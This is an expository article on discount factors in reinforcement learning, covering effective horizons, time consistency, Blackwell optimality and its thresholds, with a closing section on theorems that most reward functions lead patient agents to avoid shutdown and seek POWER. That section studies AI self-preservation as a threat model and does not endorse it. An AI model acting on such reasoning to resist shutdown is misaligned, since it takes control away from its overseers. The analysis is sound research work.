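# The discount factor in long-run agent objectives, and when it justifies a safe fallback

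## How a long-run objective is written as a discounted sum

The discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward counts compared with the same reward now. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. Economists use discount factors to describe how people save and spend. They are also part of the standard problem statement in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. In arguments about AI safety, the factor represents an agent's patience. A patient agent, with a factor close to 1, gives significant weight to what happens thousands of steps from now, which affects how it would treat an order to shut down or a chance to stop and ask for help.

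### The objective

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The probability of each next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation.

For example, a program might control a water pump. At each step while the pump works, the program can run it hard or gently. Running it hard earns a reward of 2 but has a 10% chance of breaking the pump permanently. Running it gently earns 1 and never breaks it. Once the pump breaks, the program earns nothing more. The broken state is a trap, which is a state from which the lost long-run value can never be recovered.

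Adding up the rewards does not get very far. Running gently earns an infinite total, but so does running gently every other step and idling in between, which plainly earns half as much. Discounting removes the difficulty. The agent maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over everything chance might do. As Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out, this sum is always finite if the rewards are bounded. If no reward is larger than r_max, the total cannot exceed r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is r_max/(1 − γ).

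For the pump, running gently is worth 1/(1 − γ). Running hard is worth 2/(1 − 0.9γ), because the chance that the pump still works at step t is 0.9ᵗ. With γ at 0.9, the two policies are worth 10 and about 10.5, so the program runs the pump hard. With the same pump, rewards and risk but γ at 0.99, they are worth 100 and about 18, so it runs the pump gently. The two policies are worth the same at γ = 10/11, or about 0.91, and above that the program runs the pump gently.

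These raw values are awkward to compare across discount factors, since they grow with γ even when nothing else changes. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%. The remedy is to multiply the sum by (1 − γ), which gives the normalised value. A constant reward of 1 per step is then worth exactly 1 at any discount factor. Running the pump hard has a normalised value of about 1.05 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.18 at γ = 0.99. (As γ approaches one, the normalised value of a fixed policy approaches its average reward per step.)

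The quantity 1/(1 − γ) also serves as a measure of how far ahead the agent looks, its effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Share of total weight inside it | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63% | 4,603 |

The effective horizon is only a rule of thumb, since more than a third of the weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it more strictly as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For a constant discount factor γ, that number is the base-γ logarithm of ε, rounded up. The last column of the table gives it for ε = 0.01.

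### The length of a step

The meaning of a discount factor depends on how long a step lasts. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a reward a year away keeps less than 3% of its weight, because 0.99³⁶⁵ is about 0.026. A factor of 0.99 per year is equivalent to about 0.99997 per day and gives an effective horizon of roughly a century.

The same mistake can happen within a single machine. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) studies what happens when a controller acts more often. At 10 actions a second, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of ten seconds. If the designer raises the rate to 50 actions a second without changing γ, the horizon shrinks to two seconds, and it approaches zero as the steps get shorter. To keep the horizon fixed in seconds, the factor for a step of δt seconds has to be the per-second discount factor raised to the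 power δt, which is about 0.998 at 50 actions a second.

One can also choose the horizon first and calculate γ from it. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated engine in which combustion waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. A wave completes a lap in about 3.7 of the model's time units, while the changes of operating mode that the controllers were meant to bring about usually take 10 to 100. Holme and colleagues set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time between actions and T is the desired physical horizon. Judging whether a γ of 0.99 or 0.999 makes an AI system patient over days or years requires the same conversion between γ and physical time.

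### Three readings of gamma

Even with the step length fixed, people mean different things by the number.

The oldest interpretation of γ treats it as the agent's preference for sooner rewards over later ones. It then corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, or about 1% per step when γ is 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts economists, who treat γ as a basic fact about a person's preferences, with reinforcement learning practitioners, who tend to treat it as a setting to tune.

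Gamma can also be the probability that the process continues at each step. Suppose the agent does not care about delay, but at every step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, after which no reward arrives. A reward t steps away then reaches the agent with probability γᵗ, so the expected plain sum equals the discounted sum. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes γ this way. If an agent discounts for delay by γ and also faces a hazard, meaning a probability p per step that something irreversible ends its rewards, its combined factor is γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.999 and a hazard of 1% per step, the combined factor is about 0.989, and the effective horizon drops from 1,000 steps to 91. The pump's 0.9γ is the same formula with p = 0.1.

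Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the survival reading of a constant γ may misdescribe cases where the ending depends on states or actions. They give "someone shutting down a robot" as an example of an ending that comes from outside, independently of what the agent does. But arguments about AI systems that resist shutdown concern agents that can affect how likely shutdown is. For such an agent, the model has to include shutdown as an event that the agent's choices make more or less likely, as breakage is for the pump, instead of absorbing the risk into γ.

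The remaining reading is that γ is a mathematical convenience. A factor below one keeps the sum finite and helps the standard algorithms converge. These algorithms repeatedly revise estimates of each state's value. Each round of exact revision multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a single answer from any starting point. A smaller γ also reduces noise in some learning methods but adds bias. Dewanto and Gallagher call a factor chosen for such reasons artificial, and regard it as part of the solution method, not the problem. For example, an engineer might lower γ from 0.999 to 0.99 because training was unstable, which does not show that the far future matters less.

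### What justifies the form

Weighting future satisfactions by γ, γ², γ³ and so on goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility", in which a person maximises a sum of satisfactions discounted at a constant rate. Samuelson gave very little reason to prefer these weights to another falling sequence. He assumed the constant rate "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the article's real aim was to measure utility, and that Samuelson modelled choice over time only as a means to that end.

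Strotz (1955) made a better argument in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He asked whether a person who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it tomorrow. The weight a person gives a future pleasure may depend on its date or on how far off it is. If champagne on September 26 matters because that day is a birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches, whereas a weight based on delay changes. Strotz showed that when the discount depends on delay alone, plans stay consistent only if the rate is constant. With a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so a person who draws up a budget in 1956 will still want to follow it in 1957.

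An agent whose discounting is inconsistent over time can end up with no reward at all. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, wait one step for 2/3, wait two steps for 3/4, and so on. At every step it plans to wait once and then stop, so it never stops and never collects a reward. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 and the same choices waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

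Lattimore and Hutter also proved, more generally, that an agent whose weights may change with its age stays consistent exactly when its later weights are its original weights multiplied by some constant. Constant-factor discounting meets this condition, but so does weighting all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignoring any after it. Strotz's conclusion therefore requires the premise that a reward's weight depends only on its delay.

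Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), for some positive k. It fails the test if the agent applies it afresh each day. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) works out the case k = 1, where the first step of delay halves a reward's weight but the tenth cuts it by only 1/11. Such an agent may take a million dollars today over 1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer the 1.1 million when the dates are 365 and 366 days away. People often choose this way, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models.

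Fedus and colleagues, following earlier work by Peter Sozou, show that these weights can arise from the survival reading. If the agent does not know the hazard and starts with an exponential distribution of guesses about it, its chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). Its plans can still be consistent. An agent still running after a year has evidence that the hazard is low. If it revises its guesses accordingly, it weighs days 365 and 366 in the same proportion as it did at the start, which is all that Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. The reversal appears when the agent returns to its original guesses each day.

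A separate argument starts from preferences over entire futures. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience for broad classes of consumption plans. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, later fixed some technical faults in the argument and stated its core more cleanly. Under the central axiom, stationarity, if two plans have the same first period, dropping that period and moving everything else one period earlier leaves the preference between them unchanged. Under a second axiom, trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes afterwards. Together with some further conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the person maximises a discounted sum with one constant factor strictly between zero and one.

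One of those further conditions, which Bleichrodt and colleagues call tail robustness, requires roughly that a sufficiently remote future not affect a preference much. Some of the impatience in the conclusion is therefore already assumed. A person who thinks that the remote future can settle a choice made today will reject the condition, and the theorem gives that person no reason to accept it. As a description of human beings, the theorem is weakest in assuming stationarity, which people have repeatedly violated in experiments. That is less of an objection when designing an agent.

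Koopmans's plans contain no chance events or actions. Pitis adds both, using seven axioms. Four are the standard ones for choice under uncertainty. The other three are that actions the agent will never get to take are irrelevant, that its preferences before and after an action agree, and that the value of following a policy for a limited time approaches the value of following it forever as that time grows. The resulting objective is more general than the usual one. The value of an action is its reward plus a factor times the expected value of what follows, but the factor can vary with the state and action. It can even exceed one in places, provided that the future is still discounted in the long run.

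Pitis shows with an example that the extra freedom is sometimes needed. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down from one to the next but never climb back. Staying on the low, middle and high paths is worth 100, 0 and 50 respectively. These values are rational, but no three-state model with a fixed discount factor below one can reproduce both them and the values Pitis assigns to the various ways of jumping down. A model fitted to the agent's best options gives two of the paths the wrong values and ranks those two in the wrong order.

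A fixed discount factor can still represent the best policy. Pitis proves that for any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have a best policy, and for any γ below one, some reward function makes that policy optimal and gives it the correct value. Errors arise only in comparing suboptimal policies. Because the result holds for every γ below one, the best policy alone does not reveal the discount factor. An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour and must infer its rewards can attribute it to either a patient agent or an impatient one.

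### Safe fallbacks

A safe fallback is an action or policy that is always available and has an acceptable outcome. There are four main kinds. The agent can shut down, which ends its activity for good. It can pause, which stops it for a while and leaves its later options open. It can hand the decision to an advisor, which is a trusted person or policy. It can also follow a known safe routine, as the pump program does when it runs the pump gently.

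The people who provide the fallback decide what counts as "acceptable", and the agent's objective may not reflect their judgement. A pump that someone has switched off for good earns no reward from then on, just like a broken one, so the program as described has no basis for preferring the switched-off pump, even if the town strongly prefers it.

Patience can weaken or strengthen the case for a fallback. A patient agent gives heavy weight to distant rewards, so it loses more if the fallback is a shutdown that cuts them off. But if the fallback is to wait or ask for help for a few steps, the agent gives up little compared with the total reward it expects later, whereas a trap would take away nearly all of that reward.

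## What changes as the discount factor approaches one

As γ approaches one, the discounted total of any steady reward grows without limit. Running the water pump gently is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. Running it hard, for 2 per step, is never worth more than 20, because the pump then lasts only ten steps on average. The normalised values of the two policies tend to their average rewards, which are 1 for running it gently and 0 for running it hard.

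### Gain and bias

For a fixed policy in an MDP with finitely many states, the total splits into parts:

V = g/(1 − γ) + h + smaller terms,

where the smaller terms vanish as γ approaches one. The first coefficient, g, is the gain, which is another name for the average reward. The second, h, is the bias. It measures how far the policy gets ahead of a steady income of g per step, or falls behind it, over the whole future. Multiplying the equation by (1 − γ) leaves g plus terms that vanish, which is why the normalised value tends to the average reward.

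Running the pump gently has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, and running it hard has a gain of 0 and a bias of 20. A program that leaves the pump idle for 100 steps and then runs it gently forever has a gain of 1 and a bias of −100, because it stays 100 behind a program that runs the pump gently from the start. Its exact discounted total is γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9999 that is about 9,900.5, and the first two terms of the expansion give 9,900. At γ = 0.99 the exact total is about 37, while the first two terms give 0. The first two terms approximate the total well only when the effective horizon is much longer than the delays involved.

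If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, the gain is 1/2. The difference between the total reward so far and the total from a steady reward of 1/2 per step alternates between 1/2 and 0. The bias is the average of these differences, 1/4.

Outside finite MDPs, the long-run average reward may not exist. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the example of one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on. The average so far swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A theorem of Hardy and Littlewood covers such cases. As γ approaches one, the normalised value eventually stays within the range over which the averages swing, and if the averages converge, it converges to the same number. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014) apply this theorem to planning problems in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*.

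The expansion also gives a rough rule for comparing two policies. The one with the higher gain is better once the effective horizon exceeds its shortfall in bias divided by its advantage in gain. For the pump, the rule gives 20 steps, but the exact answer is 11 because the smaller terms still matter at such short horizons.

### The bribe

Suppose an agent can take a bribe of K now and earn nothing afterwards. If it refuses, it earns 0 now and 1 per step from the next step on. Taking the bribe is worth K. Refusing it is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1 − γ). The agent does better to refuse when

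γ > K/(K + 1).

The threshold discount factor is about 0.909 for K = 10 and about 0.999 for K = 1,000. The agent refuses when its effective horizon is longer than K + 1 steps.

Every agent with γ close enough to one will refuse a given bribe K. But no discount factor below one makes an agent refuse every bribe, because any K above γ/(1 − γ) will work. That threshold is 99 for an agent with γ = 0.99 and 9,999 for an agent with γ = 0.9999.

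Capping the reward per step does not prevent such a bribe from working, because the bribe can last longer. A bribe of 2 per step for n steps, with nothing afterwards, has a higher discounted value than 1 per step forever if n is at least 69 at γ = 0.99, or at least 6,932 at γ = 0.9999.

So "a sufficiently patient agent would refuse" is a claim about one environment with fixed payoffs. It does not mean that a single level of patience would make an agent refuse in every environment.

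### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has at least one policy that is optimal for all discount factors above some threshold below one. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give a short proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of a fixed policy solves a system of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, and for any given γ at least one of them is optimal. The ranking of these policies can therefore change at only finitely many values of γ, and it stays fixed between the largest of these values below one and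 one itself.

Pitera and Stettner (2026) note in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that the crossing points divide the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. The pump has two segments, which meet at γ = 10/11.

The same policy can be best over several separate ranges of the discount factor γ. One of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples includes a choice between a reward of 1 now and a delayed option that gives 6 at the next step and −8 at the step after. The delayed option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. An agent with γ below 1/4 takes the immediate 1, and so does an agent with γ above 1/2, because it gives the later loss enough weight. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can switch arbitrarily many times as γ increases. Testing an agent at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore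 does not establish what it would do at 0.999.

A Blackwell optimal policy has the highest gain. Among the policies that tie on gain, it has the highest bias, and further terms of the expansion break any remaining ties. For instance, a single reward of 1 now and a single reward of 1 at the next step both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1. Every agent with γ below one still prefers the earlier reward, which has the larger third term in the expansion.

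Pitera and Stettner note that the theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. It also does not carry over directly to agents that are averse to risk in the total reward they collect. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so such an agent's attitude to risk changes over time, and its best policy usually changes from step to step.

### How close to one the threshold can lie

Blackwell's theorem shows that the threshold is below one but does not give its value. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived the first general bound on it that needs no assumption about how the states connect. Their bound depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards, and the common denominator of the probabilities and rewards. Any bound needs some information of this kind, because a larger bribe can always push the threshold closer to one.

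The bound is extremely loose. For the pump, it guarantees only that the policy stops changing before the effective horizon reaches about 2 × 10²³ steps, but the policy actually stops changing at 11 steps.

In October 2026, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, published a much tighter one. Earlier proofs compared every pair of policies. The new proof compares only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. For an MDP with n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W in size and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, the effective horizon at the threshold is at most

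1 + 4WMⁿ⁻¹B,

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding the half down. For the pump, n = 2, W = 2, M = 10 and B = 3, so the bound is 241 steps.

The bound still grows exponentially with the number of states, and Allamigeon and colleagues show that no proof can avoid this. In their example, an agent can stay where it is for zero reward, or accept a penalty to attempt a climb. At each stage it moves up with probability 1/M and otherwise falls back to the start. At the top it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Suppose the climb has ten stages, so the MDP has only 11 states, with M = 10 and a penalty of 1 per attempt. A climb then succeeds once in ten billion attempts, and attempting it is worthwhile only if the effective horizon exceeds about ten billion steps, which is more than 300 years at one step per second.

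An agent with γ = 0.999 is patient by ordinary standards, but its discount factor is far below the threshold given by the general bounds. Results about Blackwell optimal policies apply to it only if the threshold for its particular environment is lower than 0.999, which the general bounds will rarely establish.

Without chance events, a shorter effective horizon is enough to achieve the best average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that a horizon above 8Wn³ is enough, which is 8 million steps with 100 states and rewards no larger than 1. Full Blackwell optimality can require a much longer horizon even without chance events, because the agent must also choose correctly among policies with equal average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic examples in which the required horizon grows faster than any fixed power of the number of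 states.

### Learning a policy for the limit

So far the agent has known its environment exactly. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) ask what an agent can learn from experience without that knowledge. Their subtitle, *Bellman Optimality Is All You Can Get*, summarises the answer.

The paper's opening example compares two policies, one with an average reward of 2 and the other with an average of 2 + θ, where θ is a small unknown number. The first policy also collects more reward at the start, which gives it a higher bias. The second policy is better in the long run if θ is positive, and the first is better if θ is negative. If θ is exactly zero, the averages tie and the first policy is better because of its higher bias. More data lets a learner estimate θ more precisely, but no finite amount can show that θ is exactly zero.

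Even so, the probability that Boone and Tuynman's learning algorithm recommends a wrong policy falls to zero as data accumulates. The algorithm treats policies as tied if their estimated averages are close enough, then compares them on bias and later terms. The tolerance for a tie shrinks to 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million.

A learner often cannot stop and certify its answer at a chosen level of confidence. Boone and Tuynman prove that it can do so exactly when the MDP has a single Bellman optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if, in every state, its action gives the highest long-run average reward and, among actions that tie on that, the highest sum of immediate reward and the bias of the next state. The same condition applies whether the learner wants a Blackwell optimal policy or only the best average reward.

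All of this assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm relies on this assumption because it explores by choosing actions at random. In the pump example, it would eventually break the pump.

### What breaks at γ = 1

Setting γ to one and maximising average reward directly would avoid the thresholds, but it would also make the agent indifferent to any finite loss. Leaving the pump idle for a million steps and then running it gently has the same average reward as running it gently from the start. It is never a mistake to put off starting for one more step, but a program that always puts it off gets no reward. A Blackwell optimal program starts at once, because waiting would lower its bias.

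Khan and Stinchcombe build this indifference into their definition of patience, under which patient preferences rank two plans as equal whenever they differ in only finitely many periods. They apply the definition to a depleted fishery. A patient planner is willing to stop fishing for as many seasons as recovery takes, because the lost seasons count for nothing in the limit, and then takes the largest catch the stock can sustain forever. This is an attractive fisheries policy, but a planner with the same preferences would have no reason to object to a thousand further seasons without fishing.

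A second problem is that there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can wait as long as it likes before it starts collecting reward. If it starts at step t, it receives t/(t + 1) per step from then on, so waiting longer always brings a slightly higher reward per step. The normalised value of starting at step t is γᵗ × t/(t + 1).

| γ | Best wait (steps) | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9 or 10 | 0.82 |
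| 0.9999 | 99 or 100 | 0.98 |
| 1 | none | approaches 1 but never reaches it |

For γ below one, the best wait is roughly the square root of the effective horizon. At γ = 1 there is no best wait, because every finite wait is worse than a longer one. Taking the limit of the best policies as γ approaches one does not solve this. The waits grow without bound, so the limiting policy never cashes in and earns 0, even though the best achievable value tends to 1.

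Hutter found the same failure in agents with a known lifetime that maximise their average reward over it. In Hutter's version the agent can collect a single reward that grows with waiting, and it does best to hold out until its last step. An agent with an infinite lifetime has no last step, so it waits forever. (The agent in Lattimore and Hutter's stopping example also never collected, but there the cause was that its plans were inconsistent over time. Here the agent never changes its mind.)

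Blackwell's theorem does not apply to this example, because there is no limit on how many steps the agent can wait. If the agent has to cash in by step 1,000, the MDP is finite and a Blackwell optimal policy exists, which is to wait the full 1,000 steps. An agent follows this policy only if its effective horizon is at least a million steps.

Some results about agents that avoid shutdown cover only γ = 1 and need to be checked separately for smaller discount factors. Tasks that always end within a set number of steps, like the training episodes of reasoning models, can use γ = 1 because their total reward is still finite.

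### Agents that grow more patient with age

An agent can also pass every fixed threshold without ever having γ = 1. Discounting meets Lattimore and Hutter's consistency condition if a reward's weight depends only on the agent's age when the reward arrives. If a reward at age k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights from age k onward add up to 1/k.

For such agents, the effective horizon can be defined as the total remaining weight divided by the weight of the current step. Hutter calculates it for several weightings, including a constant discount factor (the first row).

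| Weight of a reward at age k | Effective horizon at age k |
|---|---|
| γᵏ | 1/(1 − γ) |
| 1 up to age m, then 0 | m − k + 1 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k + 1 |
| 1/k¹⁺ᵋ, for a small positive ε | about k/ε |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k ln k |

With the third weighting, the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. The weight it gives the next step relative to the present one is k/(k + 2), which is 0.9 at age 18, 0.99 at age 198 and 0.999 at age 1,998. It accepts a bribe of K if it is younger than K and refuses if it is older, so every fixed bribe eventually stops working, although a large enough one succeeds at any age. When the agent can delay cashing in, it still does so after a finite wait. Its best wait is 10 steps if the opportunity first arises at age 100, and 100 steps if it first arises at age 10,000.

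A lengthening horizon also brings the discounted value closer to the long-run average in changing environments. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for one step, then 0 for two steps, 1 for three, 0 for four and so on. The average reward tends to 1/2. For an agent with weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the normalised value of the remaining rewards also tends to 1/2 as the agent ages. With a constant γ, that value keeps swinging between numbers ever closer to 0 and 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon. Hutter proved that if the average and the normalised value both converge, they converge to the same number, for any bounded rewards and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

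*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested such agents in simulation. An agent whose discount weights fell as a power of its age at first kept taking an immediate reward and ignored a better delayed one. As its horizon grew, it switched to collecting the delayed reward and kept to that policy. Agents with constant discount factors always followed their plans. An agent with hyperbolic discounting did too, except at one tested setting, where it planned at every step to take the immediate reward once more and then pursue the delayed reward, which it never did. These results match the theory but come from a very simple environment.

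Hutter finds a horizon proportional to age appealing because no one has to choose a time scale in advance, and because people seldom plan further ahead than they have lived. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes the same point but also expresses unease about limiting the horizon from the outset. Such a horizon also makes patience depend on when the agent's clock started. A copy that restarts at age 1 is impatient again, even if it keeps everything the original had learned.

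Raising γ as the agent ages is not an equivalent shortcut. If the agent always applies its current γ to the whole future, next year's agent, with its higher γ, may reject this year's plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) treats the problem as a game between the agent's successive selves. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under mild conditions, such games have at least one solution in which no single self would gain by deviating. There can be several. In their stopping example, stopping at odd-numbered steps and stopping at even-numbered steps are both solutions, but the first yields 1/2 and the second 2/3.

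Small inconsistencies in discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter showed that the agent's regret, measured against the plan it would have chosen at the start, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its discount weights from each step to the next. Rounding errors in a constant discount factor, for example, cannot cause endless postponement.

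## The view that most patient agents avoid being switched off

Whether a patient agent accepts being switched off depends on its rewards, and nobody knows what rewards future AI agents will pursue. Researchers can instead ask what most reward functions favour, where a reward function assigns a reward to each state. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any final goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of the thesis into theorems about MDPs. They fixed the states, actions and transition probabilities, varied the rewards, and counted how many reward functions make each choice optimal.

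### Nine rooms and an off switch

Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can enter any of nine rooms on the next step, where it stays forever. Every state, including shutdown, gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its visit distribution, which is the discounted number of steps it spends in each state. At γ = 0.9, shutting down gives 1 for the start state and 9 for the shutdown state. Going to a room gives 1 for the start state, 0.9 for the hub and 8.1 for the room. Both lists add up to 10, the effective horizon. A policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward of its state.

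Let S be the reward in the shutdown state, H the reward in the hub and M the highest reward in any of the nine rooms. The agent does better to avoid shutdown when

(1 − γ)H + γM > S.

At γ = 0, only the next state matters. H and S are equally likely to be the larger reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for half of the reward functions. As γ approaches one, only M matters, and shutdown is optimal only if S is the largest of ten rewards. Avoiding it is therefore optimal for nine in ten reward functions. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the fraction at any γ in between is exactly 0.5 + 0.4γ.

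How much patience this takes depends on the distance to the rooms. In the last column of the table, a corridor of 100 states replaces the single hub between the start and the rooms.

| γ | Avoid shutdown, rooms next to the hub | Avoid shutdown, rooms behind 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 89.6% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 89.96% | 86% |

When the rooms are close, an agent with an effective horizon of ten steps already behaves almost like an infinitely patient one. Extra patience changes its behavior only if its best options are far away.

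Patience also leads a few agents to choose shutdown. With the single hub, 45 in 110 reward functions switch from favouring shutdown to favouring avoiding it as γ rises from 0 to near 1, and 1 in 110 switch in the opposite direction. In the latter, the hub has the highest reward and shutdown the second highest, so an impatient agent goes to the hub for one step of high reward, while a patient one shuts down.

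### Power as average value

Turner and colleagues also define a measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve, which they write in capitals as POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the best discounted total the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front normalises what remains. In the example, the hub has a POWER of 0.9 (the expected maximum of nine draws) and the shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5, whatever the value of γ.

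So the hub has more POWER even for an agent with γ close to zero, although such an agent goes there only half the time. An action that leads to more POWER can even be optimal for fewer reward functions, because gaining POWER can require a detour that is not worthwhile for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example at γ = 1 in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

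One of their smaller results distinguishes shutdown from a pause. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore loses almost no POWER by entering a pause that it can end when it likes. The result does not cover a pause that only the operators can end.

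### What "most" means

Drawing every reward independently from one distribution is open to objection, so Turner and colleagues instead start from any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states. Suppose shutdown has the highest reward of the ten permanent states. Swapping its reward with that of room 1 gives a new reward function for which room 1 is best. The swap never turns two different reward functions that favour shutdown into the same one, so in the limit the rearrangements that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour avoiding it.

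A choice is better for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that choice as favour the alternative. If ties count as favouring the choice, then at least half of the rearrangements favour it. The theorems apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions.

"At least half" is a much weaker claim than nine in ten, which comes from having nine rooms to swap with. If no two rewards are equal and γ is close enough to one, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in exactly nine in ten rearrangements.

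### Which results hold for which discount factors

Two of the paper's main results hold for every γ from 0 to 1, one about POWER and one about which action is optimal. Both need a strict symmetry. The visit distributions available on one side must include an exact copy, with the states relabelled, of those available on the other. (The result about POWER can ignore options that are never uniquely best. The result about optimal actions also requires that the agent cannot reach the states concerned in some other way.)

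The hub example lacks this symmetry. After shutdown, all the remaining weight falls on one state, but every route through the hub splits that weight between the hub and a room. The theorems that cover every γ therefore don't apply, and their conclusion about optimal actions can be false at a low γ. If γ is 0.1 and the twelve states have rewards of −1, −10, −100 and so on, shutdown is optimal in 56 of every 110 rearrangements of those rewards. Letting the agent stay in the hub restores the symmetry, because staying there forever has the same visit distribution as staying shut down, with the two states swapped.

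Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetry conditions are hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable results are about average reward, the γ = 1 case, and compare the shares of time the agent can spend in each state in the long run. By Theorem 6.13, if one group of these long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, the larger group is at least as likely to contain the best outcome for most reward functions. The theorem requires that the two groups share no states with the other outcomes that could be best.

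Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which an agent can stay forever. If the agent could stay in some other state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the given one. The agent may still pass through the given state, as a robot can pause in the middle of a room and move on. But an agent cannot leave a permanent shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown entirely. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but not its score. In one position, going left leads to immediate death and the other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes, so not going left is optimal for most reward functions.

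Only some of this carries over to a γ slightly below one. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to one. The share of reward functions that favour an action also converges as γ approaches one. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between that limit and their average-reward results to future work. The connection takes only a short argument when rewards come from a continuous distribution, because two different long-run outcomes then have zero probability of tying on average reward, and a sufficiently patient agent will pursue the outcome with the highest average. When averages do tie, the agent's choice depends on its bias, which the average-reward theorems leave out.

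As with Blackwell's theorem, how close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. In the 100-state corridor, an agent with γ = 0.99 is still far from the limit.

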